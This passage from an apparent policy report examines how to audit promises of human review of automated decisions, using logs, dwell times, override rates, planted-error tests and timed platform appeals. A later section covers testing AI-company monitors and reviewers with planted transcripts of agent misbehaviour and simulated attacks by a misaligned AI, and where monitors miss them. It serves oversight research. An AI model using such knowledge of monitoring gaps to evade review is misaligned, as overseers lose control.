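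The US federal inventory has a related gap. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses and reports that more than 85 percent of those in operation lack some of the required information about risks. An agency that left a field blank may still review every output, and a complete form wouldn't show whether it does. Under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must state whether they train the people who operate the system and whether those affected can appeal, but not whether a person reviews the outputs, or how many of them.

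### Expert opinion and surveys

Many experts consider the shortage of reviewers a problem. The US standards agency NIST ran three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and lists "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts" as a barrier. Participants also mentioned the cost of keeping a person in the loop and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff.

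The report collects opinions and does not count organisations or broken promises, so it is good evidence that practitioners worry about the problem but can't show how many organisations have it. Its support for this particular barrier is also thin, consisting of a participant's question about how human labelling fits together with AI judges and one researcher's warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems.

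Surveys of reviewers could help show how common unkept promises are, but no public survey appears to have asked people who review AI outputs, across many organisations, whether they have time to do what their employers promise. The available figures come from similar jobs. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that 71 percent of staff in security operations centres, who investigate alerts about cyberattacks, experience burnout. That figure does not measure how many alerts go unreviewed, because an exhausted analyst may still open every one.

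### Why the known cases mislead

The number of public scandals is a poor guide to how often organisations break promises of human review, unless we also know how likely a failure is to come out. Suppose 1,000 organisations promise human review and ten are caught breaking the promise. The public sees ten scandals whether 50 organisations broke it or 600. Companies that review everything they promised to review rarely make the news. One participant in NIST's workshops similarly complained that efforts to track AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

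Nominal review biases the record in the other direction, because its files look like those of a real review. Without the internal documents that reporters obtained, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have looked like decisions by doctors. A backlog like Block's is much easier for a regulator to find. Nominal reviews may therefore be underrepresented among the known cases, compared with items that nobody opened.

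The choice of whom to study also distorts the evidence. Auditors who pick risky systems will probably find more failures than they would in a random sample. Registers and published bias audits cover organisations that were willing to disclose something, and these may be better run than the rest. The known failures also include some that companies such as Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, while other companies can keep theirs private. Nobody has measured these effects, so we can't correct for them or tell whether the known cases make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

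### Frequency by kind of promise

The table gives a cautious verdict for each kind of promise. None of the evidence supports a percentage.

| Promise | Strength of the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every output | Moderate on how people behave, from experiments and company data; weak on how many organisations are affected | Nominal approval is probably common where volume is high and approving takes one click; the rate is unknown |
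| A person reviews every flag | Weak; a few cases, including Block's legal duty to investigate alerts | Unknown; failure is likely where flags grow faster than staff, but some organisations have enough reviewers |
| A person decides every appeal | Moderate on delays and poor handling, from audits of 23 large services; weak on who decides | Problems with complaints are common at large platforms; how often software decides alone is unknown |
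| A person checks a sample | Very weak; few organisations state a sample size that outsiders could check | Unknown; probably the easiest promise to keep, because the organisation sets the size |

The share of decisions that people review can fall without anyone breaking a promise. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer that introduces AI and goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 without enlarging its review team to match. If the team keeps checking 100 decisions a week, its coverage falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. The insurer has broken its promise if it said it checks a tenth of its decisions, but not if it said only that it checks "a selection".

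### A study that could supply the rate

A regulator could measure how often these promises are broken with a fairly ordinary audit. It would choose one kind of promise in one industry, such as health insurers' promise that a clinician reviews every denial on medical grounds. It would collect each insurer's exact wording and decide in advance what would break each promise. Then it would pick insurers at random and inspect a random sample of cases at each. The cases must come from the full list of items due for review, because a list of completed reviews would leave out every case the insurer closed without one.

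Measuring how many insurers break their promise would take a manageable amount of work. A random sample of 100 insurers from a large industry would give the share to within about 10 percentage points. If auditors checked 300 cases at one insurer and found that a person had reviewed all of them, they could be 95 percent confident that the insurer had missed no more than about 1 percent of its cases, but not that it had missed none. Checking 300 cases at each of the 100 insurers, at 12 minutes a case, would take 6,000 hours. That is about a year's work for six auditors who each spend five hours a day on cases and work 210 days a year.

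Auditors would also need to know how long reviewers spend on each output and what share of errors they catch, in order to detect reviews that are done in name only. Participation would have to be compulsory, because insurers that knew their reviews were poor would be the least likely to volunteer.

Some existing oversight could be used to measure how often companies break these promises. In March 2026, twelve US states were piloting a tool to help insurance regulators gather information about companies' use of AI. If examiners asked every insurer for the same data on reviewers and cases, the results could be combined into a rate. For appeals to large platforms in the EU, there is no need to sample companies, because auditors already visit nearly all of them every year. The auditors would only need to use the same test at each platform to check whether qualified staff supervise decisions on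 complaints, and publish the results in the same form.

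## Auditing the records of review

A regulator running the study described above could check each insurer by comparing its records with each other and with its promise of human review. The same method works for any organisation that opens its records. Most of the evidence is in ordinary business records, such as event logs, shift rosters and letters to customers, which different departments keep for their own purposes.

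At the lender from the earlier example, reviewers sign off 600 rejections each day, software closes another 600 when their deadline passes, and the manager's dashboard counts only the completed reviews. The audit covers 20 working days, or 24,000 rejections.

### Turning the promise into a testable sentence

A lender's promise that "a person reviews every rejection" is too vague to audit, because it doesn't specify who may do the review, what counts as one or when it must happen. An auditor could test the promise if it said, "Before the lender sends a rejection letter, an employee with the power to reverse the decision opens the applicant's file and records her own decision." Each part of that sentence can be checked against a record, such as the date of the letter or the employee's permissions in the software. The auditor and the lender should agree on the wording before anyone looks at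 the data. Otherwise the lender could decide afterwards that a glance at a summary page counted as a review.

If the lender had promised to check only a sample, the promise should state the sample's size and how it is chosen, for example 5 percent of each month's rejections, picked at random. Checking that sample would keep the promise, but the lender might still owe every applicant the legal safeguards for automated decisions. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the person must meet the criteria for meaningful involvement every time. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody is involved in the unchecked decisions.

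The guidance may change, since the ICO published it as a draft in March 2026. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*.

### What to request

The ICO's audit framework, *Human review*, is a good starting point for a list of records. Under the framework, organisations should log every override and the reasons for it, record what reviewers took into account, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. If they outsource the work, they should check that the contractor reviews outputs at the right stage. They also need a way to re-examine past decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The framework doesn't define a manageable caseload, so the auditor has to work that out from the records.

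| Record | What to ask for | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Items due for review | Every rejection in the period, taken from the system that sends the letters | A list from the review tool omits items that never reached it |
| Event logs | The times at which each item entered the queue, a reviewer opened it and someone decided it | These give the waiting time and the dwell time |
| Reviewer identities | A code for each reviewer, with her software permissions and training dates | They show whether a person decided and whether she could have reversed the result |
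| Closure codes | The code for each closed item and the meaning of every code | "Resolved" may include items that expired |
| Rosters and payroll | Shifts, leave and paid hours, or a contractor's invoices | They limit how much review could have taken place |
| Quotas and bonus rules | Daily targets, and anything that links decisions to pay or discipline | Reviewers may have lost money by being careful |
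| Software settings | Rules that close or approve items automatically, with the date of each change | They explain sudden changes in the queue |

The request for quotas should also cover any limit on how often reviewers can disagree with the system. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, advice from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), warns that an organisation might cap the number of automated decisions its staff can dispute, or make disputing them have bad consequences for staff.

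Many logs lack the detail these tests require. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the AI Act, looks for a timestamp, the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags, all linked to the version of the AI system. It treats logging only a sample of events as a gap. Those fields would show who decided a case and when, but an auditor can't calculate dwell time from a single timestamp. The AI Act's minimum retention period is only six months, so her first letter should ask the organisation to stop deleting logs.

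### Matching items due with items opened

The most basic test is to match every item due for review with a record of a person opening it. For the lender, the auditor starts with the 24,000 rejection letters. The closure codes show that software closed 12,000 cases at their deadline. Reviewers signed the other 12,000, but suppose the event log shows that they opened only 9,000 of those files and approved the remaining 3,000 from a list on screen. At least 15,000 applicants were then rejected without anyone opening their file, which breaks the promise whatever later tests show about the other 9,000.

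A review queue can look normal when items never reach it, as Anthropic's did while the filters and logging for its contractors' conversations were off, so starting with the queue would not be enough. Because the lender's list of rejections may also be incomplete, the auditor can also pick 50 letters at random from the outgoing post and trace each back to a file.

The same comparison could resolve some disputes between companies and regulators. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the Dutch data protection authority said in a 2026 case against Uber that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated such decisions. If Uber's logs from 2018 to 2022 still exist, checking which employee, if any, opened the driver's record before each deactivation would provide strong evidence of who is right.

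A match proves only that the file was opened from a reviewer's account. The reviewer may have closed it immediately, or a colleague or script may have been using her login. Even if the file was never opened, the reviewer may have seen the same documents in another system.

### Comparing hours and reading times

Paid hours set an upper limit on how much review could have happened. The lender paid its four reviewers for 480 hours on rejections over the 20 days. At 12 minutes per file, that is enough for 2,400 proper reviews, so the staffing formula alone rules out 12,000 of them. Naito argues that oversight becomes nominal when the load persistently exceeds reviewers' time, so the auditor should make this comparison week by week to distinguish a persistent overload from one bad week, such as during a flu outbreak.

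If the files were open for 150 hours in total, the auditor has to find out what the reviewers did in the other 330 paid hours. They may have been doing other work, such as answering the phone. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work. The reviewers may also have read documents outside the review tool, in which case the 150 hours understate the time they spent on review. A total above 480 hours would also be suspicious, because it would mean that reviewers opened several files at once, shared accounts or left files open overnight.

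The next step is to compare the dwell time on each file with the time needed to read it. In an example from the AEPD, an employee must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. She would have to read 21 pages a minute, which is generally impossible. The lender's files are shorter. If a reviewer has to read 1,500 words in each file and reads 250 words a minute, the reading alone takes six minutes.

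The lender's average dwell time is one minute, but very different ways of working can produce the same average, so the auditor should plot all 9,000 dwell times. Suppose the plot has two peaks, with 8,400 files open for about 30 seconds and 600 open for about eight minutes. Reviewers could then have read at most 600 files in full, or 2.5 percent of all rejections. The auditor should find out what distinguishes those 600. If they are the borderline applications, the reviewers were using their limited time sensibly. If one employee handled nearly all of them, she may be the only one reviewing files properly.

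| Stage | Rejections | Share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Lender sent a letter | 24,000 | 100 percent |
| Reviewer signed (the dashboard's "completed reviews") | 12,000 | 50 percent |
| Reviewer opened the file | 9,000 | 37.5 percent |
| File stayed open long enough to read | 600 | 2.5 percent |

Auditors should also split these figures by what the machine recommended. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the regulator's examination of employers' recruitment tools. Managers often concentrated on candidates with high scores and rubber-stamped the low scores, or never intervened in those cases, although most employers believed that their managers made the decisions. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score, but only glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them.

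An overall average would hide this. If a manager spends six minutes on each of 200 green candidates and four seconds on each of 300 red ones, who most need a second look, the average is almost two and a half minutes.

### What dwell time cannot show

Logs of what a reviewer clicked are more informative than how long a file was open, since it can stay open while the reviewer is away. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care physicians did after opening 616 electronic alerts about their patients. They went straight to the patient's record in 34 percent of cases. The other alerts stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds. A lender could similarly check whether the reviewer opened the applicant's income documents or only the page with the score.

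The physicians opened the record after 55 percent of alerts that recommended something about medication, but after 28 percent of those that only gave information. Many of the informational alerts probably required no action, so the physicians were not necessarily careless. An auditor therefore needs to know which documents a case calls for before she treats an unopened one as a failure.

Reviewers can also make a real effort and still miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their work, and their logs would have shown plenty of activity. But they missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular problem.

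Short dwell times can also have innocent explanations. An application without a signature may take ten seconds to reject. Cigna similarly argues in its defence that its doctors needed only basic information for many denials. The auditor can test such a claim by having a competent reviewer re-examine a random sample of the fast decisions without a time limit.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends giving reviewers a sample of completed workflows and asking them to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the system used and where someone could have intervened. Organisations should then measure the accuracy and speed of the answers. This is better than asking reviewers whether they are careful, because the auditor can compare their answers with the records. If reviewers can't reconstruct a case even with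 unlimited time, the tool probably doesn't give them the information they need, and slowing down won't help.

### Batches, odd hours and the age of the queue

Bulk approvals are usually easy to find because many decisions share a timestamp or follow each other within a second or two. The lender's 3,000 unopened files might appear in groups of 50 during the last half hour of each shift, which would suggest that reviewers were rushing to meet a quota. Decisions recorded during an employee's leave or after her shift may mean that software was using her account.

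Very regular processing times can also suggest that decisions were automated. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, found highly standardised processing times at TikTok and X. It took them as a sign of large-scale automated decisions that the platforms had not labelled as the law requires. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a platform might hold back its replies and send them at fixed intervals, which an outsider can't see. An auditor can check for this in the event log.

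Other unusual patterns can have harmless causes too. Some tools save decisions in batches, so 50 careful reviews may receive the same timestamp. The reviewer may also have applied one considered decision to 50 copies of the same item, as Meta does with duplicate notices. Decisions logged outside working hours may reflect overtime or a computer set to another time zone. The auditor should check when the reviewer opened each item before concluding anything from when she signed it.

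To check whether items are leaving the queue because people have reviewed them, the auditor counts the waiting items by age at the end of each day and plots closures by age. If the lender closes cases after five working days, about 3,000 rejections that nobody will ever read are waiting at any time. None is more than five days old, so nothing is overdue and the dashboard shows no backlog. But the plot shows 600 cases a day closing at exactly five days, a spike that would not appear if the team were keeping up.

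Auditors should calculate an item's age from when it first entered the queue, since some tools reset it when a manager reassigns the item. They should also compare any sudden fall in the backlog with the history of the software settings. If 8,000 items disappear overnight and someone changed the closing rule the previous afternoon, the new rule probably closed them. If the queue contains only recent items and there are no such signs, reviewers could be working promptly, but they could equally be signing everything on arrival without checking it.

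### Comparing overrides with errors

The override rate is informative only if the auditor knows how often the system is wrong. Suppose the system errs on 2 percent of cases, and one of the lender's reviewers approves 2,000 rejections without overriding any. She has then approved about 40 wrong rejections.

It's possible that she normally catches some errors and was unlucky this time. To see how many she could plausibly be catching, let *c* be her catch rate. The chance that a given case contains an error and that she overrides it is 0.02 × *c*. The chance that she goes through 2,000 cases without an override is therefore:

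(1 − 0.02 × *c*)^2000

The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *c* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

1. 1 − 0.02 × *c* = 0.05^(1/2000) = 0.9985
2. 0.02 × *c* = 0.0015
3. *c* = 0.075, or 7.5 percent

If she caught 7.5 percent of errors, she would have a run like this only one time in twenty, so her real catch rate is probably lower. Dividing three by the expected number of errors gives almost the same answer without a calculator (3 ÷ 40 = 0.075).

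The same calculation shows when a lack of overrides means little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That is too strict for small numbers of cases. If the system errs on 2 percent of cases, even a perfect reviewer has a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors in 50. A run without overrides becomes suspicious at the usual 5 percent level only after about 150 cases. If the system errs on only one case in 2,000, a month without overrides may simply reflect its accuracy.

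The error rate has to be measured independently of the reviewers' own decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends re-evaluating past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answers, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The people who re-evaluate the cases should not see the original reviewers' decisions.

The audit doesn't need a large sample. The EDPS gives sampling 10 percent of decision logs as an example, but for the lender that would mean 2,400 files and 480 hours, as much time as its reviewers had for the whole period. Re-examining 300 files would take 60 hours. If six of them are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. Even at 0.7 percent, the upper limit on the reviewer's catch rate rises only to about 21 percent.

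The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that a reviewer can detect them from the file. If one software fault caused all 40 errors, she may have missed a single problem 40 times, and the 7.5 percent limit would be too precise. If the files lacked the information needed to detect the errors, the result reflects the contents of the files more than the reviewer's performance.

### High override rates and override targets

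Reviewers can have a high override rate without reviewing carefully. In hospitals, "overriding" an alert usually means dismissing it, which takes one click. Clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said they were more likely to click through and ignore alerts when busy with something urgent. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* notes that such overrides can lead to errors. The auditor should find out whether accepting or overriding an output takes less effort. A rejection that requires a written explanation, as at the UK Home Office, is better evidence of thought than a dismissed hospital alert.

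Frequent, well-founded overrides may show that reviewers are vigilant, but they also point to a problem with the system. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly is deficient and should stay out of use until the organisation has dealt with the risks.

If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it without reading anything. If the lender told the reviewer to override 2 percent of cases, she could pick 40 of her 2,000 at random. Her override rate would match the system's error rate, but on average she would correct fewer than one of the 40 errors and wrongly reverse about 39 sound decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with the reasons for rejections and with reviews of individual cases. For the lender, that means re-examining samples of both overrides and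 approvals.

Comparing reviewers with each other adds some evidence. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee high-stakes decisions, and that organisations record how often these reviewers agree. If two reviewers reject outputs that a third always approves, the third's work deserves a closer look. Agreement among all three proves less, because they may share an automation bias. Ghanem suggests having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's answer. That didn't make physicians more accurate in the heart-sound trial, but it would show auditors how often reviewers drop their own judgement for the machine's.

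### The cost to reviewers

These tests involve monitoring workers who are often already under pressure. A reviewer who knows her employer times every file may leave files open to look thorough, or stop asking a colleague for advice because the conversation shows up as idle time. Timing can also count against experienced reviewers, since an expert may need four minutes for a file that takes a beginner twelve.

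Most of the tests need only the event logs that the review tool already produces. Recording screens, keystrokes or faces would help show whether a reviewer was reading or had left the screen idle, but people can look at a page without thinking about it, so the extra evidence is hardly worth the intrusion. Re-examining a sample of decisions is a better way to assess the quality of review, and it doesn't require watching the reviewer.

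The auditor can also begin without names, using reviewer codes and total paid hours per shift, while someone outside the reviewers' line of management keeps the list that links codes to people. Names become necessary if one reviewer's decisions look unreliable, because the organisation then has to find and re-examine that reviewer's cases. Wrongly rejected applicants have a strong claim to re-examination, and that claim outweighs the reviewer's interest in staying anonymous to the auditor.

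When review fails, the reviewer is often the wrong person to blame. In 2019, the UK regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). Even a conscientious reviewer at the lender couldn't demonstrate this, because the daily quota left too little time for each file, so the auditor should look at the quota first. The EDPS recommends responding to failures by reviewing the whole system rather than scapegoating, and allowing staff to halt the system without fear of reprisal.

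Some gaps in the log are breaks that reviewers should take. The EDPS recommends mandatory "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, such as moderators who watch violent videos. An auditor who counts these breaks as missing review time would give the organisation a reason to abolish them.

### What to do with each finding

None of these findings is conclusive without a further check, except that items nobody opened break a promise to review every item.

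| Finding | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer items opened than due | Software closed items or never queued them | Closure codes and the history of the settings |
| Decisions on unopened items | Bulk approval from a list | Whether reviewers saw the documents in another system |
| Log shows far fewer hours than payroll | Other duties, or reading outside the tool | Rosters and logs from other systems |
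| Log shows more hours than payroll | Idle screens, several open files or shared accounts | Overlapping sessions and login records |
| Dwell time shorter than reading time | A high quota, or cases that need only a simple check | Re-examine a sample of fast decisions |
| Short dwell times only for low scores | Reviewers accept those scores without reading | Compare error rates for low and high scores |
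| Decisions outside shifts | Overtime, delayed saving or software using a reviewer's account | Overtime records and the time each item was opened |
| Many closures exactly at the deadline | Automatic closing | Trace a sample of those items to see if anyone opened them |
| No overrides despite known errors | Automation bias, lack of time or a penalty for disagreeing | Quotas and bonus rules, then a test with planted errors |
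| Override rate exactly on target | Reviewers are meeting a quota | Re-examine a sample of overrides and approvals |

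## Testing review with planted errors and from outside

An audit of records can show that a reviewer had a file open for eight minutes, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. The most direct way to find out is to put known mistakes into her queue and count how many she catches.

Ordinary records are a poor guide to how well review works because they don't show the errors that reviewers missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used an AI tool to look for mistakes in published AI papers, faced the same problem. Checking the 316 possible mistakes that the tool reported could not show how many it had overlooked, so the study inserted 90 mistakes into copies of papers and measured how many the tool found.

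An auditor could instead re-examine past decisions, but when errors are rare this takes far longer than planting errors. If the lender's system is wrong in 2 percent of cases, she would have to read about 3,000 files to find 60 errors, which would take 600 hours at 12 minutes per file.

### Choosing and hiding the errors

The best planted errors resemble mistakes the system has already made, such as those revealed by successful appeals. At the lender, a test file might contain payslips showing a monthly income of €4,200 while the software has recorded €2,400. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on short financial reports, used similar errors, including transposed digits and figures from the wrong period or another company.

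The test should also include files with important information missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and together they found 93. The seven that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may be better at noticing omissions, but a test with only visible mistakes would not show whether they are.

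Some planted errors should be harder to spot than others, and some files should contain no planted error, because otherwise a reviewer who overrode every rejection would get a perfect score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its errors as subtle, clear or blatant and spread them over three copies of each paper, so that no copy had implausibly many. It kept a fourth copy clean to count false alarms.

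Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. The lender's reviewers sign 600 rejections a day, of which about 12 are wrong. Three planted errors a day would raise the error rate only from 2 to 2.5 percent and add up to 60 over 20 working days. Planting all 60 in one day would be quicker but misleading, because people find errors more easily when errors are common, as in the luggage experiment described earlier.

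Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which files are tests. Someone outside the reviewers' line of management should keep the list of test files.

### Preventing harm

Nobody should suffer if a reviewer misses a planted error. The lender should therefore invent applicants for the test and never alter a real person's file. The lender's software also has to recognise the invented applicants after the reviewer has decided, so that they don't end up in credit records or official statistics.

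AI companies can test transcript review quite safely, because reviewers usually read transcripts after the agent has acted. The company can record misbehaviour in an isolated test environment and add the transcript to those that reviewers normally receive. A planted flaw in code is riskier and needs an automatic block that keeps the code out of the company's systems even if the reviewer approves it.

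The test also takes reviewers' time. Sixty files at 12 minutes each take 12 hours, and if the employer doesn't add those hours to the schedule, reviewers have that much less time for real applicants.

### Scoring the result

Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 45 of the 60 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 75 percent, but another 60 errors of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for the true rate:

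Range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.75), *n* is the number of planted errors (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is (0.782 ± 0.114) ÷ 1.064, or about 63 to 84 percent. The lender can conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of such errors, but it can't tell whether that share is closer to a sixth or a third.

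A test of this size gives little information about any one reviewer. If each of the four gets 15 planted errors and one of them catches 11, the range for her catch rate is about 48 to 89 percent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport security staff, strongly recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough. It also advises accounting for the difficulty of each test image, since one screener may get harder images than another.

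The lender should decide before the test what counts as a catch. A reviewer who overrides a rejection because the applicant has a good credit score, without noticing that the income is wrong, has not caught the planted error. The lender should also check each override of a file with no planted error, because the reviewer may have found a real mistake that the test's designers missed.

Running the test twice, once under the normal quota and once without it, would show how many errors reviewers miss because they are rushed. *Counting the Bandages* ran a comparable test on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one figure per report, and all of them when it could look up nine. According to the paper, this is not direct evidence about people, who may also miss errors in the places where they do look.

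### Finding where errors get lost

An organisation that plants errors at the start of the process tests its monitor and queue as well as its reviewers. Giving the errors straight to the reviewers tests only the reviewers. Suppose the invented AI company from the staffing example adds 100 transcripts of serious misbehaviour to its agents' sessions over 20 days, and follows each one.

| Stage | Planted transcripts reaching this stage | Lost here | Share passed on |
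|---|---|---|---|
| The AI monitor flags the transcript | 100 | 20 | 80 percent |
| A reviewer opens the flagged transcript | 80 | 20 | 75 percent |
| The reviewer recognises the problem | 60 | 15 | 75 percent |

The reviewers again catch 45 of the 60 errors in the sessions they open, but the company as a whole catches only 45 of the 100. It promised that a person would review every flagged session, so the 20 flagged sessions that nobody opened break the promise. The 20 errors the monitor missed don't break it, because those sessions were never flagged, and neither do the 15 the reviewers missed, unless those sessions were reviewed in name only.

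The company can also use the table to decide what to fix. If reviewers opened every flag and still caught 75 percent of the problems in them, the total would rise from 45 to 60. It would also rise to 60 if reviewers opened only as many flags as they do now but caught every problem in them. A monitor that flagged every problem would raise the total only to about 56. Here, hiring enough people to read every flag is probably more realistic than getting the existing reviewers to miss nothing.

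### Airport screeners and laboratories

US airports have used planted errors for decades. In 2000 the Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system called Threat Image Projection, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The system randomly inserts fictional images of items such as guns among the X-rays of passengers' bags and records how screeners respond.

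Planted errors test reviewers well only if they resemble real ones. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to check the realism of fictional threat images by comparing how well screeners detected them with how well they detected real threats. A company could similarly ask experienced reviewers to pick out the planted files from a mix of planted and real ones. If the reviewers did better than chance, the planted files would need to be made more realistic.

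Officials hoped that the airport system's test images would also make screeners more diligent, and seeing targets more often does help people to find rare ones. A catch rate measured while test images keep appearing may therefore fall once they stop, so an organisation that tests its reviewers for one month a year can't assume that they do equally well in the other eleven.

Clinical laboratories in the United States must analyse samples whose correct results only the tester knows, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues cite this rule and the airport system as precedents for AI companies. The laboratory test is weaker than the airport one in that staff can usually tell which samples are tests, because these arrive separately from patients' samples. The results therefore measure what a laboratory can do when it knows it is being checked. The sanctions are a strength, since an AI company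 that did badly in a voluntary test could keep the result to itself.

### When reviewers suspect a test

The main weakness of planted errors is that people behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests therefore probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. A reviewer may notice that invented applicants never call, or that odd files tend to arrive on Monday mornings, and read those files more carefully.

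The event log can partly show whether reviewers recognise invented files. If they spend longer on invented files without a planted error than on similar real ones, they have probably recognised them. Comparing files that contain errors would be weaker evidence, because anyone who finds a mistake needs extra time to deal with it.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Litvak and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* both acknowledge that it is unclear how closely their planted errors match the mistakes in real papers. An organisation that designs its own test has a reason to choose easy errors, so an outsider should choose the errors or at least approve them. Re-examining even a few hundred ordinary decisions would also help. If reviewers caught 75 percent of the planted errors but had let through five of the six real errors found in that sample, the planted errors were probably too easy.

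### Proposals for AI companies

Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) both want AI companies to test their oversight with planted misbehaviour and report the results. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo propose a single overall figure, the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. For the invented company, that share would be 55 percent.

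GovAI asks for more detail. It recommends that companies report:

- the share of AI output that they monitor, for each type of use;
- the share of simulated attacks that reach human review;
- the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection;

It also calls for simulated attacks that resemble those a real misaligned AI might attempt. The invented company would report that 60 percent of the attacks reached a person, who escalated 75 percent of those. The two figures are more useful than Apollo's single one because they show whether attacks are missed before or after they reach a reviewer. However, the company should count an attack as having reached a person only if somebody opened the transcript. Otherwise, flags that expire in the queue will look like reviewers' mistakes.

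Apollo's proposal has the advantage of covering all of a company's AI agents, including any that nobody monitors. Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors' conversations for almost a year. Harmless test messages designed to set off the filters would have produced no flags, which could have exposed the fault within days.

Apollo would also separately measure the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of review, and from the start of review to a remedy. A sudden increase in the total could be a sign to a government that reviewers are overwhelmed. The separate measurements matter because extra reviewers can shorten the second part but may not shorten the third, which took up most of the delay in the OpenAI incident described earlier.

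A third idea from Apollo is to plant flawed proposals among the decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, and report how many of them people reject. This would be a good test of whether senior staff think for themselves, but it is hard to do in secret. A committee that makes ten such decisions a year would soon notice three planted proposals, and three results would be too few to show much about its judgement.

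Pistillo and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, no company had published a test of this kind on the people who review flagged activity. In the closest experiment, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among permission prompts. This shows that such tests are practical, but the testers were approving an agent's actions in advance and were not on the company's safety team.

Companies might reasonably object that publishing exactly which flaws get through would help attackers. Apollo's proposal allows confidential reports to the government, and a company could publish its overall rates without describing the flaws.

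### Timed appeals

Outsiders can't plant errors in a company's internal queue, but anyone can report a post or appeal against a decision and time the answer. The German organisation HateAid did this on five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. For *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid reported 301 pieces of content that its lawyers considered illegal and filed 134 complaints with the platforms.

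In 2024 TikTok answered 76 percent of the complaints after exactly 30 minutes. Other decisions arrived at half-hour intervals, for example after one day, seven hours and 30 minutes. No human team works this regularly, but TikTok may have held back decisions that a moderator had already made. TikTok says that software first checks reports of illegal content against TikTok's own rules, and that a person considers the law only if the software finds no violation. That explains fast answers to reports but not to complaints, which EU law forbids platforms to decide solely by automated means.

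X decided 88 percent of complaints within an hour and 30 percent of reports within ten minutes. It says human oversight covers all of them. HateAid doubts that this is possible in a few minutes, but a moderator can judge a short post in less than a minute if there is no queue. A fast decision would be stronger evidence against human review if the appeal were about a long video. If a platform rejected an appeal about a 40-minute video after three minutes, nobody would have watched the whole video, although a moderator who knew where to look might not have needed to.

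A test can also show that some reports get no decision. YouTube acknowledged every report from HateAid but sent no decision on 48 percent of them in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025. On TikTok, HateAid reported illegal comments disguised with emojis or unusual letters, which people understand easily but filters often miss. In 2024, HateAid received no decision on 71 percent of these reports for at least three months. This suggests more strongly than any processing time that nobody had looked at them, though some decisions may not have reached HateAid.

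HateAid says its results are not representative. It avoided the main legal risk by reporting content that was already online, since posting illegal content as a test could itself be a crime. An outsider who submits invented loan applications or insurance claims without the company's consent could be committing fraud. A consumer group can avoid this by asking real applicants to record when they appealed and when they got an answer.

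### Requests for data

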